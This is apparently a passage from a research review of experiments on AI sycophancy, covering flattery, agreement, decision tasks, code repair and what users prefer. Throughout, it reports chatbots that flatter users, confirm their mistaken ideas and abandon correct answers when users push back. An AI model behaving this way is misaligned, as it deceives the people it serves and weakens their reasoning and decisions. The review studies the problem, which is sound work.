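Eder and colleagues varied a chatbot's opinion and personality in one experiment with 1,000 people in the UK. GPT-5 argued one side of a question, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, and talked like either an extrovert or an introvert. The researchers assigned both at random, so the chatbot matched some participants' views or temperaments by chance. It defended its assigned side for three to five minutes regardless of what the participant thought, so it wasn't flattering those it agreed with.

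People rated a chatbot as more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion, and they were more satisfied with the conversation. Trust rose by about 0.22 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closer match in opinion. A closer match in personality did not raise trust (the estimate was −0.07). Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that a reserved person may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved chatbot.

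This is the best evidence so far that agreement does more than manner to make people trust a chatbot. But the experiment couldn't really test whether people trust a chatbot whose manner seems like their own, because extroverts saw the introverted chatbot as more similar to themselves than introverts did. It also covered only one personality trait. *Vibe Check* (2025) calls the evidence on personality matching contradictory, but cites a text-based health assistant for which matching five broad traits brought no significant benefit either.

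### Who changes their mind

Participants in the same experiment thought the chatbot argued more persuasively when it agreed with them, but they moved further toward its position when they had started out disagreeing with it. If this is right, people misjudge what influences them, and an agreeing assistant may change their opinions less than critics fear.

One objection is that people who already agree have less room to move. Eder and colleagues report that only about 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. That addresses people with no room to move, but not those with little. Someone at 4.5 on a five-point scale can move half a point toward an agreeing chatbot and three and a half points toward a disagreeing one.

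Even a perfect reasoner whose confidence could still rise would move less in response to agreement than to disagreement. A user who is 90% sure that a policy would work puts the odds at 9 to 1. A fact that favours the policy and multiplies those odds by 1.5 raises the user's confidence by about three points, to 93%. An equally strong fact against the policy lowers it from 90% by about four points, to 86%.

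A second problem is that people's answers can vary between measurements even when their opinions don't change. Suppose someone's settled view of space exploration is a 4, but they happen to answer 4.4 before the conversation and 4 after it. They would appear to have moved 0.4 points toward the critical chatbot if they talked to that one, or 0.4 points away from the favourable one. People with high first scores are more likely than others to have answered too high, and people with low first scores too low. The pattern that Eder and colleagues found could therefore arise to some extent even if agreeing and disagreeing chatbots were equally persuasive. A group that answered the questions twice without discussing the topic would show how much of the pattern to subtract, but the experiment didn't include one.

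Neither problem undermines the finding that the chatbots influenced people. On average, participants moved about 0.2 points toward whichever side the chatbot took. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so unreliable answers would have shifted both groups in the same direction, but the groups moved in opposite directions.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found something similar with 83 people. Sixteen of the 27 who talked to a chatbot that opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 9 of 29 who had a balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 who had one that reinforced their view. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, but the difference between the opposing and reinforcing ones was not. In the gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, agreement and disagreement moved people about equally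 far from the control group. These results suggest that disagreement moves opinions at least as much as agreement does, but they don't show that agreement is harmless. Agreement could also make people surer of an opinion without changing it, and Eder and colleagues didn't measure certainty.

There is firmer evidence that people misjudge how much they have been persuaded, because other researchers have found this by different methods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and to a control chatbot. They rated the two about equally likable and convincing. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant has influenced them.

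### Agreement with and without praise

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separately varied whether a chatbot agreed with users and whether it complimented them. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, choosing the subject because opinion on it was fairly evenly split. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. One version then argued for the participant's side, while the other kept giving pros and cons. Each version was either complimentary, with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

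| Chatbot | Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Participants whose opinion held or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, shifts to the user's side | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, stays balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral, shifts to the user's side | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, stays balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Praise made agreement look insincere. Among people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". Without praise, a chatbot that agreed seemed more authentic than one that gave balanced replies. One man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it was programmed to do so and thought he had been making good points, which is the same mistake the naive user makes in the formal models.

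Sun and Wang conclude that combining praise with agreement reduced trust, while agreeing neutrally increased it. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model in which the chatbot's behaviour affects how authentic it seems, which in turn affects trust. But in the same data, praise and agreement also raised trust in two other ways. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to find fault, and praise gave them more of a sense of human contact. A chatbot that praised and agreed therefore lost trust by seeming less authentic but gained it in these other ways, and the authenticity scores don't show whether trust rose or fell overall.

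The drop in irritation and fault-finding could matter more for reasoning than trust does. Sun and Wang asked, among other things, whether people had found themselves looking for flaws in the way the chatbot presented information. Someone who looks for fewer flaws is less likely to catch a mistake. But Sun and Wang combined the questions about fault-finding with others about feeling angry or annoyed, so the drop in the total could come from either.

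Average attitudes toward self-driving cars did not change significantly, but a chatbot that made supporters keener and sceptics more hostile could leave the average where it was. The last column of the table shows that, in both tones, more people kept or strengthened their original opinion after talking to the chatbot that took their side. But Sun and Wang didn't test these differences for significance, and with about 56 people assigned to each version, chance could produce gaps of this size. The measure also counts people whose opinion didn't change as "reinforced". The average change they list next to these rates was slightly smaller for the agreeing chatbots (0.34 and 0.40) than for the balanced ones (0.45 for both).

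The experiment varied the chatbot's manner by comparing praise with formality, but neither chatbot matched the user's style. The complimentary chatbot was also more conversational, so we can't separate the effect of praise from that of informality. Participants barely noticed the difference, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

### Manner and what people do

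A few experiments kept a chatbot's purpose the same, changed how it talked, and recorded what people did. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, all raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then divided an imaginary €10 between this charity and one they already favoured. The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on the split, though it did affect what people thought of the chatbot. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent but tended to donate more after talking to them.

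*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it tailored its replies to the user's context. With every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving a proposal to rejecting it, against the experts' view.

Friendliness seemed to affect performance in an experiment by Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), *Mind the Style*. Participants had to find an embassy on a map. Of those whose chatbot gave directions in a friendly style, 76% picked the right building, compared with 62% of those whose chatbot was terse. A third group, which followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

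Both chatbots had the same route, but the friendly one also repeated directions when someone seemed confused and occasionally mentioned landmarks. These additions may have helped more than its tone did. The directions were always meant to be right, so the task rewarded trusting them. Derner and colleagues therefore couldn't learn whether a friendly style also makes people follow bad directions.

There is some evidence that a chatbot's matched style might make people more likely to accept bad advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave community health workers a mixture of correct and incorrect advice. Across all the chatbots, the workers accepted 58.7% of the incorrect advice on fairly clear-cut cases. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, they accepted 90% of it, significantly more than with a neutral chatbot. This shows that something other than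 the content of advice can make people accept bad advice, even in their own line of work. But the chatbot claimed to be a friend rather than matching the workers' style, so the study doesn't show that a matched style would have the same effect.

### What is missing

Little of this evidence suggests that style by itself changes what people believe. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, the extroverted chatbot moved opinions by 0.198 points and the introverted one by 0.200. Cheng and colleagues found that tone made no difference to judgments of quarrels, and Rathje and colleagues traced the change in political attitudes to the facts a chatbot supplied rather than its validation. But nearly all these chatbots had a fixed manner. Brandt and Wang adapted style to the individual, but measured satisfaction and trust, not whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

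A direct test would need a style matched to each user, content that stays the same, and questions with known answers, and none of the experiments described here combined all three. In such a test, everyone would get replies that make the same claims with the same confidence, and only the wording would vary. Keeping the confidence the same would be hard, because a model that rewrites a reply in a user's casual style could easily change how certain the reply sounds. For example, "She's def not a fan" sounds surer than "she may dislike you". Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models on warmly reworded replies made them less accurate, so researchers would have to check any rewritten replies before showing them to anyone.

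The comparison group could get replies matched to another participant's style, much as Bailenson and Yee replayed an earlier participant's head movements in virtual reality. Style would then vary equally in both groups, so a difference between them couldn't be due to one chatbot's style being less stable.

The experiment would also have to include some wrong answers. Suppose matching users' style raises the share of answers they accept by ten percentage points, whether the answers are right or wrong. If 90 of 100 answers are right, users accept nine more correct answers and one more wrong one, which probably helps them overall. If only 50 are right, they accept five more of each. An experiment that used only correct answers, as the map task did, would make the matched style look helpful in both cases.

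The experiment would need to be large, because any effect of style is probably small. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people accept wrong answers. If each person judged one answer, the experiment would need about nineteen times as many people as Brandt and Wang had.

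## Experiments on decisions and problem solving

In some experiments, people had to find a rule, divide money or repair code. Researchers could see what they did and often check whether it was correct, which is hard to do when the subject is gun control or an old quarrel. In two of these experiments, people did much worse with an agreeable or default assistant than with one that showed them things they hadn't expected. The largest experiment also included decisions made without an assistant. Compared with those, people were slightly more accurate when they used an ordinary chatbot, even though it favoured whatever they already leaned toward.

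### Finding a number rule

Batista and Griffiths formally modeled an assistant that makes up examples to fit the user's guess, and tested the idea with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work it out. Most people tested triples that fitted their first guess. Someone who suspected even numbers going up in twos would try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it passed. But the rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so triples like this could keep passing without exposing the mistake.

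In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and an assistant running on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. The 557 participants started with 2, 4, 6, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did the same after each of two further triples. The assistant came in five versions:

| Assistant | What someone who guessed "up in twos" might see next | Found the rule |
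|---|---|---|
| Random | 18, 4, 10 | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise, and whatever triple the model chose | 11.8% |
| Confirming | 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Whatever triple the model chose | 5.9% |

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random triples as with the default model. By the third round, average confidence had risen by 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and 5.4 with the default one, but had fallen by 20.6 with the disconfirming assistant and 56.8 with random triples. Some people who found the rule with random triples probably lost confidence even though they were right, because if they had all stayed as sure as they were at the start, the others would have had to lose an average of about 81 points.

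The people who grew surer of a wrong rule may have reasoned correctly from a false assumption, that the assistant picks at random from the triples that follow the rule. If the numbers can go up to 100, 125,000 triples fit the rule "even numbers", but only 48 fit "even numbers that go up in twos". Someone who assumes a random choice should therefore consider 8, 10, 12 about 2,600 times likelier under the narrow rule than under the broad one. The naive user in the formal models makes the same false assumption.

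Random triples may have worked better than disconfirming ones because they ruled out more patterns at once. The triple 2, 8, 14 rules out "up in twos" but suggests "up in equal steps", while 18, 4, 10 also shows that the numbers needn't increase. Batista and Griffiths didn't test this explanation. They also found no significant difference between the disconfirming and confirming assistants (p = .143), although they had predicted one. The disconfirming assistant did significantly better than the default only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

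More participants dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the ones who found the random triples baffling. Dropout can't account for the large differences, though. Even if 16.1% of the random group had also failed to give a final rule, and we counted all of them as failures, about 25% of the group would still have found the correct rule. The smaller differences are less certain.

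Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model acted much like the confirming one, which would make it sycophantic without any instruction to be. They infer this from how similarly people did with the two models, but their test of similarity was lenient. It allowed a difference of 11.9 percentage points, so a discovery rate three times the default model's could have counted as equivalent. The default model may also have favoured obvious triples such as 8, 10, 12 regardless of what people guessed, which would be unhelpful but not sycophantic.

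The agreeable assistant was instructed to validate people's thinking and make them feel intelligent. About twelve of its users found the rule, compared with about six users of the default model. With roughly a hundred people in each group, chance could easily produce this gap. Still, the result does not fit well with the idea that flattery itself did the damage, and it suggests that what people saw mattered more than how warmly the assistant praised them.

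### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used thirty decision problems that other economists had assembled, so they couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a particular result. Some problems had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most involved real money.

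Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of these problems. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Its default version had a prompt meant to imitate ordinary consumer products, and a more flattering version had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Everyone made some decisions with each version and some with no chatbot.

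Both the default and the flattering chatbot tended to support the participant's leaning. Another model read the transcripts and recorded the considerations each chatbot raised for and against that leaning. On average, 62% of the default chatbot's considerations supported it, compared with 77% of the flattering chatbot's.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this pushed people further in the direction they already leaned by comparing the choices of people who leaned opposite ways. With no chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the default chatbot narrowed the gap to about 0.81. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, not significantly different from having no chatbot. More flattery therefore removed most of the narrowing but didn't drive people further apart than they were without a chatbot.

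The default chatbot also reduced people's errors on the seven problems with correct answers, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The gain is modest, given that a current model can calculate a tax bill itself, but the chatbot had instructions to keep most replies to about two sentences. People also became more certain of their answers, by 0.14 standard deviations on these problems and 0.12 on the others.

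With the flattering chatbot, the gain in accuracy was smaller and less certain, at 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations depending on the statistical model. But people became at least as sure of their answers as they did with the default chatbot, and significantly surer on problems without a correct answer. This looks like the beginning of overconfidence, although the analysis didn't directly measure whether each person's certainty matched their accuracy.

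#### What the narrowing means

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect, because three of the 30 problems offered only two options. Someone who would have chosen "yes" anyway can't move further toward it, so any change counts as movement toward the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how sure people were, the reduction was about 0.14. Even so, the estimates suggested narrowing in 25 of the 30 problems, and only one problem, about what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even borderline evidence of the opposite.

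Choices can also move closer together without getting better. In one problem, three strangers with $3 each secretly decide how much to put into a fund, which the experimenters increase by a fifth and share equally. One participant who leaned toward putting in little talked to the default chatbot, which calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, although the group would gain, and suggested a moderate sum. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the flattering chatbot, which described their experience of ungenerous people as a valuable guide, and put in nothing.

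The first participant gave up about 97 cents to benefit the other two. Whether that was the better choice depends on what the participant cared about. A chatbot that tends to propose compromises could make people's choices more similar without teaching them anything. The gain in accuracy on problems with correct answers is therefore better evidence that the chatbot helped than the increased similarity of choices.

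Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it mentioned things people had overlooked, and they tested several other explanations. If people had noticed the flattery and reacted against it, more flattery should have produced more narrowing, but it produced less. If the chatbot had only made answers more random, accuracy shouldn't have risen, but it did. They also checked whether people benefited from having longer to think. The narrowing was no greater on problems where people took longer, and it depended on what the chatbot had told them. But this test compares different problems. Having a group think for three minutes without a chatbot would have been a more direct test.

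Some evidence supports their explanation. The share of considerations that supported the user's side best predicted the effect on choices, followed by the chatbot's general agreeableness and then praise. People who first misunderstood a problem also seemed to benefit more, as one would expect if they were learning something, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two underlying models responded differently to the instruction to flatter. GPT-4o narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.12 standard deviations even with the instruction. GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap by 0.26 by default, more than GPT-4o did, but with the instruction the gap widened slightly (0.05, not significant). A newer model may follow an instruction to flatter more thoroughly, so its good default results don't show how it will behave in a product whose operator tells it to flatter users.

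#### What experts expected, and what companies might sell

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. About 82% predicted that it would push choices further apart. Only six experts predicted the actual result, which was that the chatbot drew choices together and flattery worked against this.

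The results would be less reassuring if the chatbot had been unusually restrained, so the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But 35 favoured that leaning less than the experiment's default chatbot had, and none favoured it as much as the flattering version. There has been no significant trend toward more one-sided replies since 2024.

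That comparison covers only first replies to new users. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile could make some models much more agreeable, so a model that looks moderate here may favour regular users more than it favours new ones.

Companies could still make their assistants more flattering if customers rewarded it. After each conversation, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later problem, and this choice was carried out for a random 1% of them. They chose the flattering chatbot again 1.5 percentage points less often than the default one, though the evidence for this difference was borderline. They also rated it a little less useful and less enjoyable. Participants wanted a chatbot's help more with complex problems and those with a correct answer, but not particularly with problems where it pushed them toward their initial leaning.

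### Repairing code

Agreement did far more damage in a study of students trying to fix faulty machine-learning programs. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student worked on two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality, each with four planted mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix each program with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

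The researchers scored the repaired programs using F1, a standard measure of predictive performance, scaled so that 0% meant no improvement over the broken program and 100% meant the result of fixing all four mistakes. The students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly above 0%. Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made the program worse.

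Students asked both chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and followed their advice about equally often. However, Bo and colleagues classed 47% of the students' work with the sycophantic chatbot as reliance on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. When one student asked a question based on a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed the idea and provided irrelevant code, which the student spent several turns trying to get to run. Afterwards the student explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

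Before and after using each chatbot, students rated how sure they were of twelve statements about the program. Their mistaken beliefs improved with the less sycophantic chatbot but not significantly with the other. The number of beliefs they got right was about the same with both chatbots, so correction mainly helped by bringing students' confidence closer to the facts.

But the experiment didn't test an ordinary assistant, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its design may have amplified the gap in performance. Before either chatbot replied, a hidden model with the list of planted mistakes worked out what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot then tended to correct the misunderstanding without being told to, which made it more like a tutor with an answer key than a default model. The sycophantic chatbot received the same diagnosis,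 with instructions to agree with the student anyway.

The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories. In pilot tests, people who asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, revealed so little about their beliefs that the two chatbots behaved alike. A student could therefore have avoided much of the harm by asking for a diagnosis before offering one, though a beginner may not know to do this.

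Sycophancy seemed to harm students less if they used chatbots often. It lowered the match between confidence and fact by about 22 points (on a scale from −100 to 100) for infrequent users but only about 4 for frequent ones. The larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann makes it doubtful that this is because people learn to see through flattery. The default chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.07 among the rest, while the flattering chatbot narrowed it by only 0.04 and 0.01. Frequent users benefited more from the default chatbot and lost more when it flattered them, perhaps because they paid more attention to what it told them.

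A sycophantic assistant does less harm when people can already do the task. Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one of them a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revise each after feedback from an accuracy-first, default or flattering chatbot. The final emails were about equally good with all three chatbots. Most adults can write a complaint without help, so they lost little when the chatbot left out a criticism, whereas the students needed their misunderstandings pointed out.

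### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain their results. The table includes the studies of politics and quarrels for comparison.

| Experiment | What it measured | Compared with | How committed people were | What the agreeable assistant offered against the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rule | Correct rule, confidence | Random examples | A guess made moments earlier | Nothing, if it confirmed the guess |
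| Thirty decisions | Choices, accuracy, certainty | No chatbot | A leaning minutes old | 38% of considerations (default) or 23% (flattering) |
| Repairing code | Performance, beliefs | A chatbot that corrected mistakes | Theories minutes old | Little |
| Politics | Attitudes, certainty | A chat about pets, or a disagreeable chatbot | Opinions often years old | Little |
| Quarrels | Self-judgment, intentions | A disapproving reply | A stake in having behaved well | Little about the other person's side |

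Much of the conflict between studies comes from their choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering assistant with both a default assistant and no chatbot. Flattery made the assistant less useful, pushing choices apart by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the default version, but people's choices were still about where they would have been without a chatbot. If the experiment had left out the decisions made without a chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann would have reported only the difference between the two assistants, and their study would have been counted among the warnings about flattery.

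The other two experiments can support only the first kind of statement. Nobody knows how many people would have found the number rule from 2, 4, 6 without an assistant, or how well the students would have repaired the programs alone. In the number task, the random triples came from someone who knew the rule. A real user who gives up a default assistant doesn't get true, unbiased examples instead, and may go with their first guess. These experiments show how much better an assistant could be, which is useful to developers, but a user deciding whether to consult one at all needs a comparison with no assistant.

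Results also depend on whether researchers measure choices or attitudes. In the thirty-decision experiment, the flattering chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were that the best choice lay on their own side, but it did not push their choices further apart. The same people made the choices and gave the ratings after the same conversations, so this is good evidence that flattery can strengthen an opinion without changing what someone does next. This may help explain why the agreeable chatbots in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* shifted political attitudes. But the students' failure to repair their programs was also behaviour, so chatbots like these can affect what people do as well.

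The effects of default models also don't divide simply between attitudes and choices. In the political experiment that included a default model, it had no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. In the thirty decisions, it slightly weakened people's confidence in their own side, if it had any effect. Most of the evidence of harm in these experiments comes from chatbots instructed to agree. The exception is the number task, where the harm from the default model may have come from poorly chosen examples.

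The explanation with the most evidence is that the effect depends on how much new information the assistant supplies. In the number task, where researchers varied the examples directly, most people made no progress when the assistant's triples all fitted their guess, but many more found the rule when the triples were chosen without regard to it. In the thirty decisions, the default chatbot leaned toward the user's side, but more than a third of the considerations it gave supported the other side. Those may have been the only new ones for someone who had thought of only one side. This fits the formal models, in which informative replies can outweigh some flattery.

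A user might be leaning toward complaining to Maya's manager. An assistant could say that the impulse is understandable and add that Maya has been covering for two absent colleagues all week. The sympathy is a kind of agreement, but the added fact could persuade the user not to complain. Sympathy alone would leave the user just as ready to complain, and perhaps more confident that complaining is right.

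Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices, but they didn't vary that share separately. Their instruction to flatter changed the considerations, the agreement and the praise together. A decision experiment that kept the praise and varied only the number of opposing considerations would show how much contrary information a flattering assistant needs to include before it does more good than harm.

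Nobody has properly tested whether the effects depend on how committed people already are to their views. Prior commitment can't explain why the number task and the code repairs went badly while the thirty decisions went well, because people had only just formed their views in all three. It might explain why the results for the thirty decisions look so different from those for the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, in which people had a stake in having behaved well. The moral decisions in the larger experiment didn't differ significantly from the others, but deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger poses little threat to a person's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved, and none of their thirty problems involved judging something the participant had already done to somebody else.

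## What users prefer and whether they notice agreement

Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, so what users like affects how readily an assistant agrees. When people say in general terms what they want from AI, they name truthfulness most often. But in one experiment, people rated an assistant lower when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement.

### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short written answers from 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries. The answers came from PRISM, a late-2023 survey with public data, in which workers imagined giving an AI its basic instructions and described how it should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and friendliness and care came second, at 23%.

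The other half may still care about the truth. The answers averaged 40 words and the workers had no list to pick from, so they wrote what came to mind. The smaller percentages are also rough, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted the assistant to lay out all sides so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted the consensus of experts. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Someone in this last group might find an assistant most truthful when it sides with them against the experts.

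Few people asked for mirroring, but their requests covered manner, opinions and self-image. One wanted Gen Z slang, another wanted replies in line with their religious views, and a third wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways". About 12% asked for some kind of customisation, but this includes people who only wanted one manner for work and another for storytelling, an example from the survey question. Another 18% objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users.

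### What people reward

The PRISM participants also chatted with AI models and rated the replies, so researchers can compare what participants said they wanted with what they liked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies. Before chatting, participants rated how much seven qualities mattered to them. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite reply to their first message.

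| Quality (average importance out of 100) | Before chatting | As a reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Gives several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Participants ranked reflecting their values last before they saw any replies, but it was the only quality that mattered more to them once they saw real ones. The subject matter may explain part of the rise, since participants had to talk about their values or a controversial topic in about 61% of the conversations. They could also mark a quality "not applicable", which removes conversations where values didn't matter from its score. But in ordinary conversations they marked "several viewpoints" not applicable almost as often, and its score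 still fell by ten points. People may therefore care more about hearing their own values than they expect to.

Of the features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link with ratings, although the survey included no question about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.7 points for a similar difference in relevance. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual, and the density of names and numbers in a reply hardly affected that impression. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, and longer replies may actually contain more information.

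People who said beforehand that they valued a quality such as factuality relatively highly tended to give better ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong in that quality. So people who ask for truth seem to reward replies that strike them as truthful, but a long reply can give that impression without being more accurate.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain, whose experiments on policy discussions and email writing were described earlier, also ran standard tests on their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The 200 people who discussed policies gave ratings on a five-point scale, and the last two rows of this table show the average ratings as differences from the accuracy-first version.

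| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after a user keeps arguing for another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Sides with both parties to the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Treated my view respectfully | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfied with the conversation | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

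The first row shows that the instructions barely changed the model's knowledge. The second row comes from a different set of questions, so the two rows can't be compared directly. Under pressure, the strongly flattering version gave up nearly all its correct answers.

The survey of models by Cheng and colleagues left open whether a model sides with whoever is asking, and the row on quarrels helps answer that. Naveed and Fain gave each version 1,591 pairs of posts that told the same story from opposite sides. The same model excused both parties much more often when it had instructions to flatter. An adviser can reasonably excuse both parties to some quarrels, but that doesn't explain the increase.

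People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it about half a point less than the default. But the flattering versions scored no better than the default on any of these ratings. The ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the default over the strongly flattering version, even though the default was nearly seven times as accurate under pressure.

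People may have disliked the accuracy-first version for reasons other than its disagreement. It was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, be brief, and not soften its corrections too much. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. Brevity alone might have made it less popular, since PRISM participants favored longer responses. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants never saw the default model abandon a fact, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone would knowingly choose a less accurate assistant.

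### Enjoyment and learning

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated the person's thinking, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default form.

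People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages that explored their own thinking in more depth. The default model affected both engagement and enjoyment in much the same way as the validating one. Lee doesn't report how large these differences were.

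Hall and Hart interpret the longer, deeper messages as a sign that people were thinking harder. That may be right, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, people who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions, though only the difference from the mildly flattering version was statistically significant. Their final emails were no better. People's feeling that they learned something is also a weak measure. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart didn't test whether people later made better decisions about their relationships.

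Hall and Hart ask in their paper's title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether the human preference for validation makes it do so, and they lean toward the second answer. Their experiment supports that answer in part, since people did prefer validation. But it compared finished chatbots, so it can't show that this preference made the default model behave like the validating one. The evidence for that comes from studies of training data. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

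### Whether users notice

Users know their own opinions, so they notice when an assistant contradicts them, and many resent it. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. Unwarranted agreement is much harder to spot, because an honest assistant also agrees when the user is right. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

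Naveed and Fain's tests suggest how hard it is for users to notice agreement. On one set of opinion questions with two possible answers, the accuracy-first version agreed with the user's stated view 55% of the time and the default version 72%. A user who knew both rates, but not which of the two versions they had, would typically need to state about 50 opinions and keep count of the replies to be 95% sure they had the default version. The strongly flattering version agreed nearly 90% of the time, so about ten opinions would be enough to tell it from the accuracy-first one. In practice, noticing is harder because few people keep count and even fewer know the rates.

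Researchers can detect one-sidedness faster than users can because they can change the user's story and compare the replies. They found that the default model sided with both parties in a quarter of the quarrels only because they gave it both accounts. A user who complains about Maya sees only the reply to their own account. To find out whether the assistant would have sided with Maya, the user would also have to write a fair version of her account.

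Praise is easier to notice than agreement. In Sun and Wang's self-driving car experiment, the combination of the two made some participants suspicious. But people who notice flattery don't always mind it. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes one person who said, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". Caddy looked specifically for people who love the praise, so the article can't show how common they are, but it does show that some users recognize the flattery and keep using the AI.

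Noticing an assistant's agreement helps a user's reasoning only if the user then discounts what the assistant says. Someone could laugh at the compliments and still come away more certain that Maya was in the wrong. None of these studies asked participants to identify a sycophantic assistant and then checked whether those who succeeded relied on it less.

### Approval as a design target

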